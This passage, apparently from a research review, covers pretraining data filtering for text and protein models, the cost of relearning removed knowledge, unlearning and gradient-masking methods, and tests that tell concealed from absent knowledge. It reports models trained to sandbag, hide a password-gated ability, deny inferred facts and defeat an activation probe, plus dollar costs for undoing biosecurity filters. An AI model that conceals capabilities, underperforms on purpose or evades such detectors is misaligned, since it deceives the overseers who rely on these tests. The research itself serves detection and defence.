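Training on the removed data closed the gap completely. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the most expensive recovery, at 3 billion parameters, cost $47 to $79 in computing. The filtered model then performed much like its twin, including when both received further training, but it became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

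This is relearning, so it reveals little about what the filtered model knew beforehand. It still matters for security, because an attacker who can get a capability for $80 has no reason to care whether it was already in the model or newly learned. But the estimate leaves out the cost of finding and preparing the data, and the tests measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to random variation in training.

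### Making relearning slower

A developer who cannot prevent relearning can try to make it more expensive. Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER*, from November 2026, adds active suppression to filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that raised the model's loss on some of the medical text they had removed. In its simplest form, this update is

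new weights = old weights + c × η × gradient of the medical loss

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training subtracts it from the weights, and suppression adds it. Here η is the normal size of an update and c sets the strength of suppression.

To test the result, Glarou and Jaggi trained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart did. The table gives the number of tokens this took.

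| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and suppression | Suppression compared with document filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

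The relative advantage is large and grew with model size, but the absolute amounts are small. In the largest model, undoing document filtering took about 100,000 tokens of text, and undoing suppression as well took about 2.1 million, or 0.01 percent of the text the model had trained on. No method prevented the models from catching up with their twins.

Suppression had modest side effects. In the largest model, it raised the loss on general text by 0.01 compared with no filtering. It raised the loss on biology questions, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to preserve, by 0.59, while document filtering alone raised it by 0.44.

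A model can also seem to know much less than it does, so a developer who looks only at its loss before release could choose the weaker defence. The training algorithm keeps running averages of past updates, and in the main experiments ordinary training and suppression each had their own. When Glarou and Jaggi made them share one set in a 224-million-parameter model, the medical loss before fine-tuning was 25.2 above the unfiltered twin's, compared with 8.1 with separate averages. But nearly all of the additional loss disappeared within the first few steps of medical fine-tuning, and relearning took less text overall than with separate averages.

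It is unclear what suppression does to the information itself. The suppressed models may know less medicine than filtered ones, or their weights may be arranged in a way that makes medicine harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi suggest examining the models' internal states to find out. The largest model was small by current standards, so the effect may not keep growing with model size.

### Why text filters seem to last longer

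Published assessments describe filtering as more durable in text models than in protein models. Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered text model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the protein filter effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

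The estimated costs of undoing the two filters differ much less than the verdicts on them. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of EleutherAI's 300-million-token fine-tuning at about $50, because they take the reported 17 hours of computing to cover four training runs. Undoing the text filter may therefore cost less than undoing the protein filter, even though the text model had more than twice as many parameters.

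The disagreement arises partly because EleutherAI compared filtering with defences added after pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues asked how many dollars an attack would cost. Filtering can be the most durable defence available even if undoing it costs less than $100.

The amount of training needed to undo filtering also depends on how recovery is tested. Glarou and Jaggi undid document filtering with 0.1 million tokens of text, about 3,000 times less than EleutherAI used, so the amount can differ far more between two text models than between text and protein models. Glarou and Jaggi's models only had to match a small twin's average loss on medical papers, and a model can lower this loss a great deal by picking up the vocabulary and style. EleutherAI's models had to answer questions that depend on particular facts, and learning the style of a paper on drug doses does not teach a model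 the dose of any particular drug.

The most important practical difference is how easily an attacker can get the missing data. Protein sequences are mostly public and already in the form that a protein model trains on. Dangerous knowledge in text is scattered across papers, and some of it may never have been published. An attacker may need expertise to find the right papers and recognise errors, and neither the $50 nor the $80 includes this work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them. It adds that retraining such models has historically taken time and skill.

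Attackers can get around the filtering of a language model's training data by putting the missing information in the prompt, but the protein models in the study have no comparable way to take in information. Some other protein models retrieve related sequences at inference time, and Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for those.

Their results are more encouraging for controlling access to data. In a model with 650 million parameters, filtering out only some families of viruses mostly affected predictions about those families, which suggests the model needed data from a family to predict its proteins well. Keeping that data from attackers could therefore keep a filter effective for longer.

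Larger models may also be more expensive to retrain. Going from 650 million to 3 billion parameters raised the cost of recovery three- to sixfold. Suppression might raise it further, although nobody seems to have tried it on protein models. If suppression multiplied the cost by 20, as it did for the largest text model in *DETER*, undoing the protein filter would still cost only about $1,600 in computing.

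## Models made to forget compared with models never taught

Developers sometimes decide only after pretraining that they should have left a topic out of the training data. Retraining from scratch would cost as much as the first run, so they usually try to make the finished model forget the topic, which researchers call unlearning.

### The retrained model as the standard

By the usual definition, unlearning should produce the kind of model that training from scratch would have produced without the unwanted text. Let D be the training data, F the part to forget, and M the model trained on D. A method achieves exact unlearning if

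distribution of Unlearn(M, F) = distribution of Train(D \ F)

where D \ F is the data without F. The definition compares distributions because training starts from random weights and shuffles the text, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models.

Some simple models allow exact unlearning. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, built image classifiers that depend on their training images only through a few sums. To delete an image, they subtracted its share of each sum and rechecked the few choices this could change. In all 2,400 deletions they tried, the result matched the model retrained without that image. But the version whose trained parts could all be updated this way sorted only 49 percent of photographs correctly into ten classes.

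Large language models are out of reach of such methods, so researchers accept an approximation. One popular version comes from privacy research and requires, for every set S of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome may be more than about 10.5 percent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

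A filtered model is an example of what Train(D \ F) produces, a model trained on the dataset D without the data to be forgotten, F. Its unfiltered twin is the model that unlearning starts from. Comparing an unlearned model with the twin alone can show that unlearning changed the model, but not whether it changed the model by the right amount. The filtered model's behavior is the standard for that. If a filtered model that never learned about Neptune invents a year for Neptune's discovery, an unlearned model that refuses to discuss planets does not meet that standard, even though it invents nothing.

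### Other goals under the same name

*Position*, the June 2026 paper on the meaning of the term, argues that much of what researchers call unlearning does not aim to reproduce the retrained model. Some of these methods lower the probability of particular answers or scramble the model's activations on a topic. Others overwrite one fact with another, train the model to refuse, or screen its output with a separate program. These methods can all still be useful.

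How researchers score unlearning methods adds to the confusion. TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, originally compared each unlearned model with a retrained one. Several later papers dropped that comparison and counted any failure to give the original answer as success, so a model that refuses every question scores very well.

A model can also lose the ability to reproduce documents but keep the skills it gained from them. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and then has to remove them. If the model can no longer reproduce the solutions but is still better at mathematics because of them, it has not unlearned them.

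Critics object that the retrained model may be the wrong target for unlearning. It may still answer the question because the same information appears elsewhere in the data, or it may invent an answer because the evidence is gone. Someone who asked a company to remove their home address would be unhappy with either result. *Position* replies that unlearning removes the influence of particular documents and does not guarantee that the model will withhold the information or answer accurately. If the address also appears in text the developer is allowed to use, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give it. A developer who wants the model to withhold the address should give that goal another name and test for it separately.

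This reply is consistent, but the standard is then only as good as the list of documents. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example with a backdoor, a hidden mark that an attacker adds to some training images so that the model misclassifies any image carrying it. When the researchers knew only 10 percent of the marked images, the attack still worked 76 to 100 percent of the time after retraining without them, because the other 90 percent were still in the data. Editing one layer of the original model cut this to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent, but one to ten steps of further training brought the attack back.

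Retraining met the standard here but did not remove the danger. The same would be true if a developer identified only a tenth of the virology documents and unlearned those perfectly. The standard therefore suits privacy and copyright, where someone can identify the documents, better than it suits dangerous knowledge, where the developer wants to remove the ability whatever its source.

Retraining a leading model just for comparison is also too expensive. *Position* recommends using the closest available substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before the model was trained on the unwanted text.

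Methods that use only the text to be forgotten face a further difficulty, because the effect of unlearning can depend on the order in which the model learned its training data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on the same datasets in different orders and then applied the same unlearning. The resulting loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, varied by over 20 percent with the order. A method that ignores the order cannot match the retrained model in every case, and developers train nearly all language models in stages.

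### Equal answers are not enough

A model made to forget something can produce nearly the same outputs as a model never taught it and still differ internally. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained one model on all the data and another on data with the unwanted part replaced by ordinary English web text. They then fine-tuned the first model until its output probabilities matched the second's almost perfectly, on both the unwanted text and the rest. When they trained both models on the unwanted text, the first relearned it significantly faster than the second learned it.

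Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a model's outputs can show that the information is gone from its hidden layers. Any model that passes such a test can be modified by adding the internal features of the original model, from before it was made to forget, to a hidden layer and connecting them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, but a probe can now recover whatever it could recover from the original. A cruder example is deleting the "cat" output from an image classifier, which stops it from ever outputting "cat" but leaves its hidden layers unchanged.

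Researchers therefore have to look inside the model, and they need a retrained model for comparison there too. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made image classifiers forget one class and then fitted a linear probe to the last hidden layer. The table shows how often the probe recognised images of the forgotten class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of photographs and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. In their own answers, all the models in the table except the original scored zero on the forgotten class.

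| Model | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned by deleting directions in the activations | 61.8% | 67.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the probe recognised the class 77.4 percent of the time in the retrained model, which had never seen it. Features that a network learns from dogs and horses are apparently enough to identify cats once a probe has labelled examples. Random labels left the probe 15 points above the retrained model, a sign that information remained. Deleting directions left it 16 points below, so that method erased more than retraining would have. On CIFAR-100, random labels left the probe at 79.0 percent, which is below the retrained model's 85.2 and so does not by itself indicate a failure to forget.

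Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose training several reference models from different random starting weights, then checking at each layer whether the unlearned model's probe score falls within the range of the reference models' scores. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) also uses the distribution of retrained models as its standard for correct forgetting.

### Reading removed answers from hidden layers

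In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues looked inside language models for answers the models were supposed to forget. A language model's last step, the decoder, turns the final activations into a score for every token. The researchers made a separate decoder for each layer, starting from a copy of the model's own. Unlike an ordinary probe, which picks a label, these decoders write out an answer. They trained each decoder on 80 percent of the questions and answers to be forgotten and tested it on the other 20 percent.

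They applied this to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 20 TOFU authors, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned BBC news articles, and Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous biology. Between them, the models had gone through six existing unlearning methods. Most, including GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, train the model against the unwanted answers while preserving its other abilities. RMU instead disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted topic.

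On TOFU, almost every method left more of the removed content readable in the hidden layers than in the model's answers. The news models had mostly stopped reproducing articles word for word, but the decoders still recovered a significant amount of the wording from several layers. In biology, models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored close to zero on written answers, but the decoders recovered substantial content from them. RMU appeared successful in earlier work that used linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but the decoders recovered removed content from it too.

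In one example, the models had to say what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with three different methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the decoder at layer 28 produced "2005" for all three.

The researchers also show mathematically how this can happen. Suppose the removed information shifts the activations along one direction by an amount μ, on top of random noise with variance τ². If μ is normally distributed, their two bounds become

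information in the activations ≥ ½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/τ²)

information in the next token ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

where ε measures how strongly the model's own decoder responds to that direction. With a variance of 4, noise of 1 and ε of 0.1, the activations carry at least 0.80 units of information and the next token reveals at most 0.04. Training can therefore suppress an answer by making the decoder ignore a direction, without changing the layers below it.

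The experiment does not show how much of the decoders' output came from knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove, because the researchers trained no decoders on a model that had never learned the material. Such decoders would probably still score above zero. The TOFU set has 20 questions about each author, so if the researchers split it at random, each decoder trained on about 16 of them, which could give away some of the answers to the rest. The year of a stag party is better evidence, since a decoder could hardly work it out from other questions, but it is a single example that the researchers chose.

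Some of the removed content was still easy to extract. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each news question, the leakage score was 96.4 for the original model and between 83.3 and 93.2 for the models unlearned with existing methods. Further training brought back more. After 75 steps on a small part of the removed text, the NPO model's overlap with the wording of the articles rose from 0.3 to 41.5, compared with 56.3 for the original model. SimNPO's rose to 78.9, well above the original, so at least part of that was new learning. Giving a retrained model the same 75 steps would have shown how much.

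Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress outputs and leave the underlying knowledge in place. They are probably right about at least some of that knowledge, given how widely the answers resurfaced. They also propose a method called PARS, which trains the model to defeat decoders at several layers. After the same 75 steps, its overlap was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. They describe this as a 61 percent reduction, but the scores they report give 35 percent.

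### Steering a topic into weights that can be deleted

Unlearning is difficult partly because ordinary training spreads knowledge of a topic across weights that are also used for other topics. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, controls which weights store knowledge of the topic during pretraining. They ran their filtering experiments with Spanish stories and Wikipedia biology to test this method.

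Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. In every layer of a 254-million-parameter model, the researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 units for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, it used all its weights to predict the text, but only the reserved ones changed. On a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The model trained normally on the remaining articles. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

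Biology text that the labels missed belongs to that last group, so it could change any weight. In practice it mostly changes the reserved weights, because they already respond to biology. Shilov and colleagues measured how much leaks into the other weights in their bilingual model. After training on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model without its reserved weights predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7 percent of that number. By comparison, a model trained on filtered data learns in full from every token the filter misses. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

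The table compares the methods on biology. Lost compute is the share of an ordinary model's training compute that each method in effect wastes. A loss of 99 percent equals a compute slowdown of about 100 times.

| Method | Lost compute, biology | Lost compute, medicine, chemistry and earth sciences | Lost compute, general topics | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
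| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU (unlearning) | – | – | – | 50 |

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to the neighbouring sciences, although the weak filter damaged them far less than either. The filters' negative figures are due to the filtered models being trained on more text about general topics, using the computation that filtering freed.

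To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. Undoing RMU took 13 million biology tokens, and undoing masking took 92 million. A less capable model might relearn more slowly for that reason alone, so the researchers also compared the masked model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same loss on general topics. The masked model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the removed knowledge was still easy to recover.

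A developer could in principle keep a second copy with the reserved weights intact for trusted users, but that copy was also poor at biology, with 85 percent of the compute lost, because so few weights had learned the subject. Looser masking reduced the loss to 30 percent with those weights in place and to 88 percent with them deleted.

### Modules for several topics

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, developed the idea further in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added a separate module of extra units to every layer for each sensitive topic. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each topic.

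The model uses its general weights and its virology module together on virology text. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only about half of the batches also update the general weights. Updating the general weights on more of these batches improves the model's general abilities, but more virology knowledge then remains after the module is deleted. During general training, the researchers sometimes switch on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules are present.

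They report results as a compute ratio, the fraction of the unfiltered model's training after which it predicted the text equally well. Lower is better for a removed topic. Their smallest experiment used children's stories, with modules for four of the 48 story topics:

| Method | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
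| Modules | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics are high because stories about aliens share most of their language with other stories. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, but fine-tuning undid nearly all of its effect. The 800-million-parameter models showed the same pattern.

Modules had the greatest advantage when labels were missing. The researchers removed half the labels from a 400-million-parameter model's training data. Filtering then let all the unlabelled sensitive text through, and the ratio on the removed topics was 0.85 with filtering, compared with 0.60 with modules. However, these labels were removed at random, while a real classifier tends to miss text that doesn't look like its target. A module might absorb less of that text. Roland and colleagues list such errors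 among their open questions.

In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using modules gave results close to those of filtering the data, and both methods left larger models with a larger relative deficit on the removed topics. Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at those topics in absolute terms than the smaller ones.

One training run with four modules gives 16 combinations of topics, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each. A developer can also restore a topic immediately by switching its module back on. But anyone who steals the complete weights gets every topic, so a developer releasing open weights would have to delete the modules first. It is unknown whether the separation survives post-training. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

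### Filtering, localised removal and unlearning compared

Localised removal in this table covers both gradient masking and modules.

| | Filtering | Localised removal | Later unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residue | What missed documents teach and what the remaining text implies | What the remaining text implies, and a smaller part of what missed documents teach | Often much of the original knowledge, some of it readable in hidden layers |
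| Cost | One pretraining run for each version of the model | One run for all versions, about 5% of compute lost on general topics with masking, and a more complicated training process | A few hours on a finished 1- or 7-billion-parameter model |
| Precision | Loses the harmless text that the filter removes | Keeps more of the neighbouring subjects than a strict filter, but less than a weak one | Varies; knowledge that the news models should have kept fell by about a quarter |
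| Reversibility | 325 to 350 steps of relearning in the biology test | 350 steps after deletion, or immediately if someone has the deleted weights | 50 steps for RMU in the same test |

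## Concealment, and how to tell it from ignorance

A filtered model, an unlearned model and a model trained to keep quiet may all reply "I don't know" when someone asks about a removed topic. The reply is concealment only if the model has the information and could give it without further training, but something it learned or an instruction in its prompt keeps it from doing so.

A model that never learned the information fails the first condition, as does a model that has undergone unlearning and can give the information only after more training. The ordinary models that Gekhman and colleagues probed fail the second condition, because they had not been trained to withhold the answers that the probe found.

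The definition does not require an intention to deceive. A model conceals in this sense even if training has only made the true answer unlikely on one topic.

### Whether a gap can cause concealment

There is a simple argument that a gap in the training data cannot cause concealment. A model can withhold only information it has, and the filter removed the information before the model could learn it. Missing text also causes no weight updates, so it cannot train the model to withhold information.

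The argument works for a complete gap, but real gaps are often partial. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840, six years before the discovery of Neptune. Liu searched the finished collection for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not checked for, and found at least four whole books that appear to date from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

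Tests of the model revealed none of this. Its loss relative to a modern model's was 38 percent higher on accounts of events after 1840 than on accounts of events up to 1820, as one would expect from a model with a real cutoff. A model can therefore seem to have a clean gap even when its data still contains some of the supposedly missing topic.

A model can also conceal something it inferred. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on answers that suited a user of one gender but never stated that gender. They also trained the model to deny knowing it. The model then gave answers that suited that gender but denied knowing it when asked. Another version gave hints about a secret word (for example, "gold") that appeared nowhere in its training text or prompt.

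The researchers gave a second model readings from the internal states of the secret-keeping model and asked it to guess the secret. The readings generally improved its guesses. As a control, they also tried readings from the original Gemma, which had not learned the secret, and these did not help. The experiment shows that a model can conceal a fact it has inferred, but this model did so only because the researchers trained it to deny that fact.

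Post-training can easily teach a model to conceal what it knows. A developer who filters out virology may also train the model to refuse questions about it. If the filter missed some documents, the model will conceal what it learned from them, and it will refuse in the same words when asked about things it never learned. An early version of talkie knew about the New Deal because Levine and colleagues' filter had missed some text. If they had rewarded that version for answering as if the year were 1930, it would have learned to conceal this knowledge.

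In principle, a filter could accidentally train a model to decline a question. This would happen if the filter deleted the documents that answer the question and kept those in which people decline to discuss it, because declining would then be the usual response in the remaining text.

### Scores below chance and direct questions

The easiest tests to run use only the model's answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows one used on patients who may be faking an impairment. On a multiple-choice test, someone who doesn't know the answers should score at about chance. A much lower score requires knowledge, because the test-taker has to recognise the right answers to avoid them.

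Random guessing on 100 questions with four options each gives an average of 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. A score of 11 is 3.2 standard deviations below that average and would occur by luck less than once in a thousand tests, so a model that scored 11 would almost certainly have some of the information.

A chance score of 25 doesn't show that a model is ignorant. When the researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour one position in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, this produces the same score as ignorance.

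Asking the model whether it is hiding something is less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about deliberate underperformance. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 3 of them and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 6. A denial is no more reliable, because training can teach a model to deny what it knows, as it did the models that kept a user's gender secret.

### A lie detector for language models

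A wrong answer does not show whether the model recognises the right one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, September 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner presents the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and checks whether the suspect responds to it more strongly. In the adapted test, the correct option in a multiple-choice question is the true detail, the wrong options are the decoys, and the model's activations are the response.

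The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, Dingeto takes the activations at the last token of the correct option and subtracts the average activations at the wrong options. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a direction:

w = average of (activations at correct option − mean activations at wrong options)

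For a new question, each option's score is the dot product of its activations with the direction w, as in a linear probe. The readout takes the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. Recognition is the fraction of questions for which that option is correct. A direction found from ten questions worked nearly as well as one found from 160.

Dingeto also measures recognition on questions the model does not know, which gives an unknown-item baseline. A question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation of the option order, which a model guessing at random among four options would do for one question in 256. The baseline was between 0.28 and 0.40 in the eight models tested, compared with 0.25 for random choice. It is probably above 0.25 because some answers can be guessed from the options and because the strict rule counts half-known answers as unknown.

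When the models were prompted to contradict what they knew, recognition was 0.70 to 0.87. The next table covers models trained to underperform and models that had gone through unlearning.

| Model | Treatment | Recognition | Unknown-item baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to imitate a weaker model | 0.63 | 0.34 |
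| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to answer well only with a password | 0.93 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Circuit breaking | 0.90 | about 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unlearning with RMU | 0.39 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearning biology with RMU | 0.36 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearning biology with NPO | 0.38 (0.85 before) | 0.35 |
| Zephyr 7B | Unlearning biology with RMU | 0.46 (0.91 before) | – |
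| Zephyr 7B | Unlearning biology with NPO | 0.51 (0.91 before) | – |

Dingeto concludes that the readout distinguishes hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. The difference is large in most rows, but the model that imitated a weaker one scored only 0.63. Such imitation may be the most realistic kind of underperformance in the table, because failing like a weaker model is less conspicuous than getting everything wrong.

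Unlearning also affected subjects it didn't target. When Dingeto removed only cybersecurity knowledge, recognition fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

Some evidence suggests that the model uses this direction when it answers. Adding the direction to the activations of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions. The readout is also most useful when Gemma gives its false answers confidently. As that confidence rose, the AUROC of a detector based on output probabilities fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of a detector based on the readout stayed near 0.95.

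### What the study means by erasure

Dingeto classifies a model as concealing an ability if a prompt, password or trigger restores it without any change to the weights, and otherwise counts the ability as erased. This criterion does not use the readout, so the agreement between the two is a real finding.

But erasure in this sense is much weaker than ignorance. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge, and Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders could recover removed content from RMU models. RMU disrupts the activations that the readout depends on, so a low score may mean only that the information is now in a form the readout can't use.

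Dingeto also notes that the readout can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had. This matters less for a filtered model, where the main worry is that it knows more than it reveals. A tester could select questions that the unfiltered twin knows, fit the direction on subjects the filter didn't remove, and use it to measure the filtered model's recognition on the removed subject. The direction should transfer to that subject, since one fitted on WMDP questions still scored 0.82 on general knowledge questions. A score at the baseline would be evidence against concealment. However, none of the models in the study had gaps in their pretraining data.

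A model trained to defeat the readout can pass this test. Dingeto trained one whose recognition fell to 0.34, near the baseline of 0.31. It still answered 71 percent of questions correctly when given its trigger. Other linear and nonlinear probes also failed on it. But without the trigger it answered only 11 percent correctly, well below the 25 percent expected by chance, so the simplest test, checking for below-chance accuracy, would have exposed it.

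### Invented people as certain ignorance

Dingeto's baseline uses questions whose answers a model seems not to know. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) wanted cases where the model was certain to be ignorant. They write that the ideal would be a model trained from scratch on text without the topic, but they consider this too expensive. Instead they used 100 questions about the fictitious authors in TOFU and compared them with 96 about Harry Potter. TOFU has been public since 2024, so newer models could have trained on it, but none of the ten models in the November 2026 study answered any of its questions correctly.

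The researchers made a copy of each question without the identifying names and subtracted the model's activations on the copy from its activations on the original. This removes most of what the two versions have in common and leaves the effect of the names. The differences for many questions about a subject should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't.

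To measure the scatter, the researchers averaged the differences within groups of questions, scaled each average to length 1, and compared the averages in pairs:

squared distance = 2 − 2 cos θ

Here θ is the angle between two averages. The result is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The scatter was higher for the invented authors than for Harry Potter in all ten models, by an average of 1.20.

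I doubt that knowledge explains all of this difference. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors. Questions about five authors would probably scatter more than questions about one world, even if the model knew both subjects equally well. A second comparison, using Star Wars, has the same problem.

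The method may also measure familiarity with a name instead of knowledge of particular facts, so questions about influenza may still cluster tightly after a filter removes only the laboratory methods from the training data. EleutherAI's filtered models and their unfiltered counterpart would allow a better test, because they differ in what they learned about one subject and would get the same questions.

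Peleg and colleagues also applied the method to unlearned models. In one version of Llama 3 8B, the answers no longer shared any wording with the originals, but the scatter had hardly changed, a sign that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Scatter didn't reliably predict how easily such knowledge could be recovered. Examples in the prompt recovered less from models with more scatter (a correlation of −0.51), but two other types of attack recovered more from models with more scatter on related measures (0.45 and 0.48). An auditor therefore couldn't treat high scatter as a sign that a model is safe.

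### Concealment and model size

All these methods require the tester to know which topic to ask about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tried to detect concealment without knowing the topic. They prompted or trained models to hide what they knew about athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. Then they asked the models for short stories on unrelated themes and trained a classifier to distinguish concealing models' stories from honest models' stories.

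The classifier recognised trained concealment with 98 percent accuracy and prompted concealment with 63 percent, where guessing gives 50. Ten graduate students scored 70 percent on trained concealment and 64 percent on prompted concealment, but often disagreed about individual stories.

Prompted concealment became harder to detect as models grew. On stories from Llama 3 70B and three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, the classifiers did no better than chance. They gave every story the same label, even though they had trained on stories from the same model, and larger classifiers did not help.

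The stories behind the March 2026 result had nothing to do with the secret, so the secret should not affect how a model that follows instructions well writes them. A large model may still reveal the secret when the questions are about the hidden topic, so the result does not mean that large models can hide everything.

Trained concealment stayed easy to detect at every size tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One likely reason is that the training had damaged the models, which wrote less fluent and more repetitive stories. More careful post-training might leave fewer traces. For an open-weight model, trained concealment is a greater concern than prompted concealment, because whoever downloads the model writes the prompt and can leave out any instruction to hide something.

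### Censored Chinese models

Researchers built most of the concealing models described so far, but the concealment in Chinese open-weight models arose in ordinary development. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often refused, changed the subject or made false claims, but sometimes answered correctly.

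The researchers compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts from replies by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Over ten replies to each question, the smaller Qwen3 model gave 26 percent of these facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty that contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, it gave 73 percent, so the additional facts must already have been in its weights.

Fine-tuning is further training, so this result alone would show latent knowledge but not concealment. But worked examples in the prompt and text-completion methods also brought out more facts, without changing the weights. Both worked on three much larger models too, from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked well on the model trained to hide a user's gender but failed on the Qwen3 models, so results from artificial secrets do not always carry over to real models.

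The Qwen3 models do not seem to believe their false answers either. When the researchers showed the models their own answers as if another model had written them, they judged the answers' accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. A model that believed the false claims should have rated them as true. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model admitted errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

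### Missing text or post-training

Chinese developers could produce such answers by filtering the pretraining data, by post-training, or both. Under the national standard, they should reject sources with too much illegal content, so there is reason to expect that some text is missing. But a complete gap in the data could not explain why some models state the facts under other conditions.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed a direction linked to political sensitivity from the activations of four models, and three of them then gave accurate answers. Removing the direction added no facts, so those three models must already have had the information. One of the four was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so only two or three of the models that answered accurately were Chinese.

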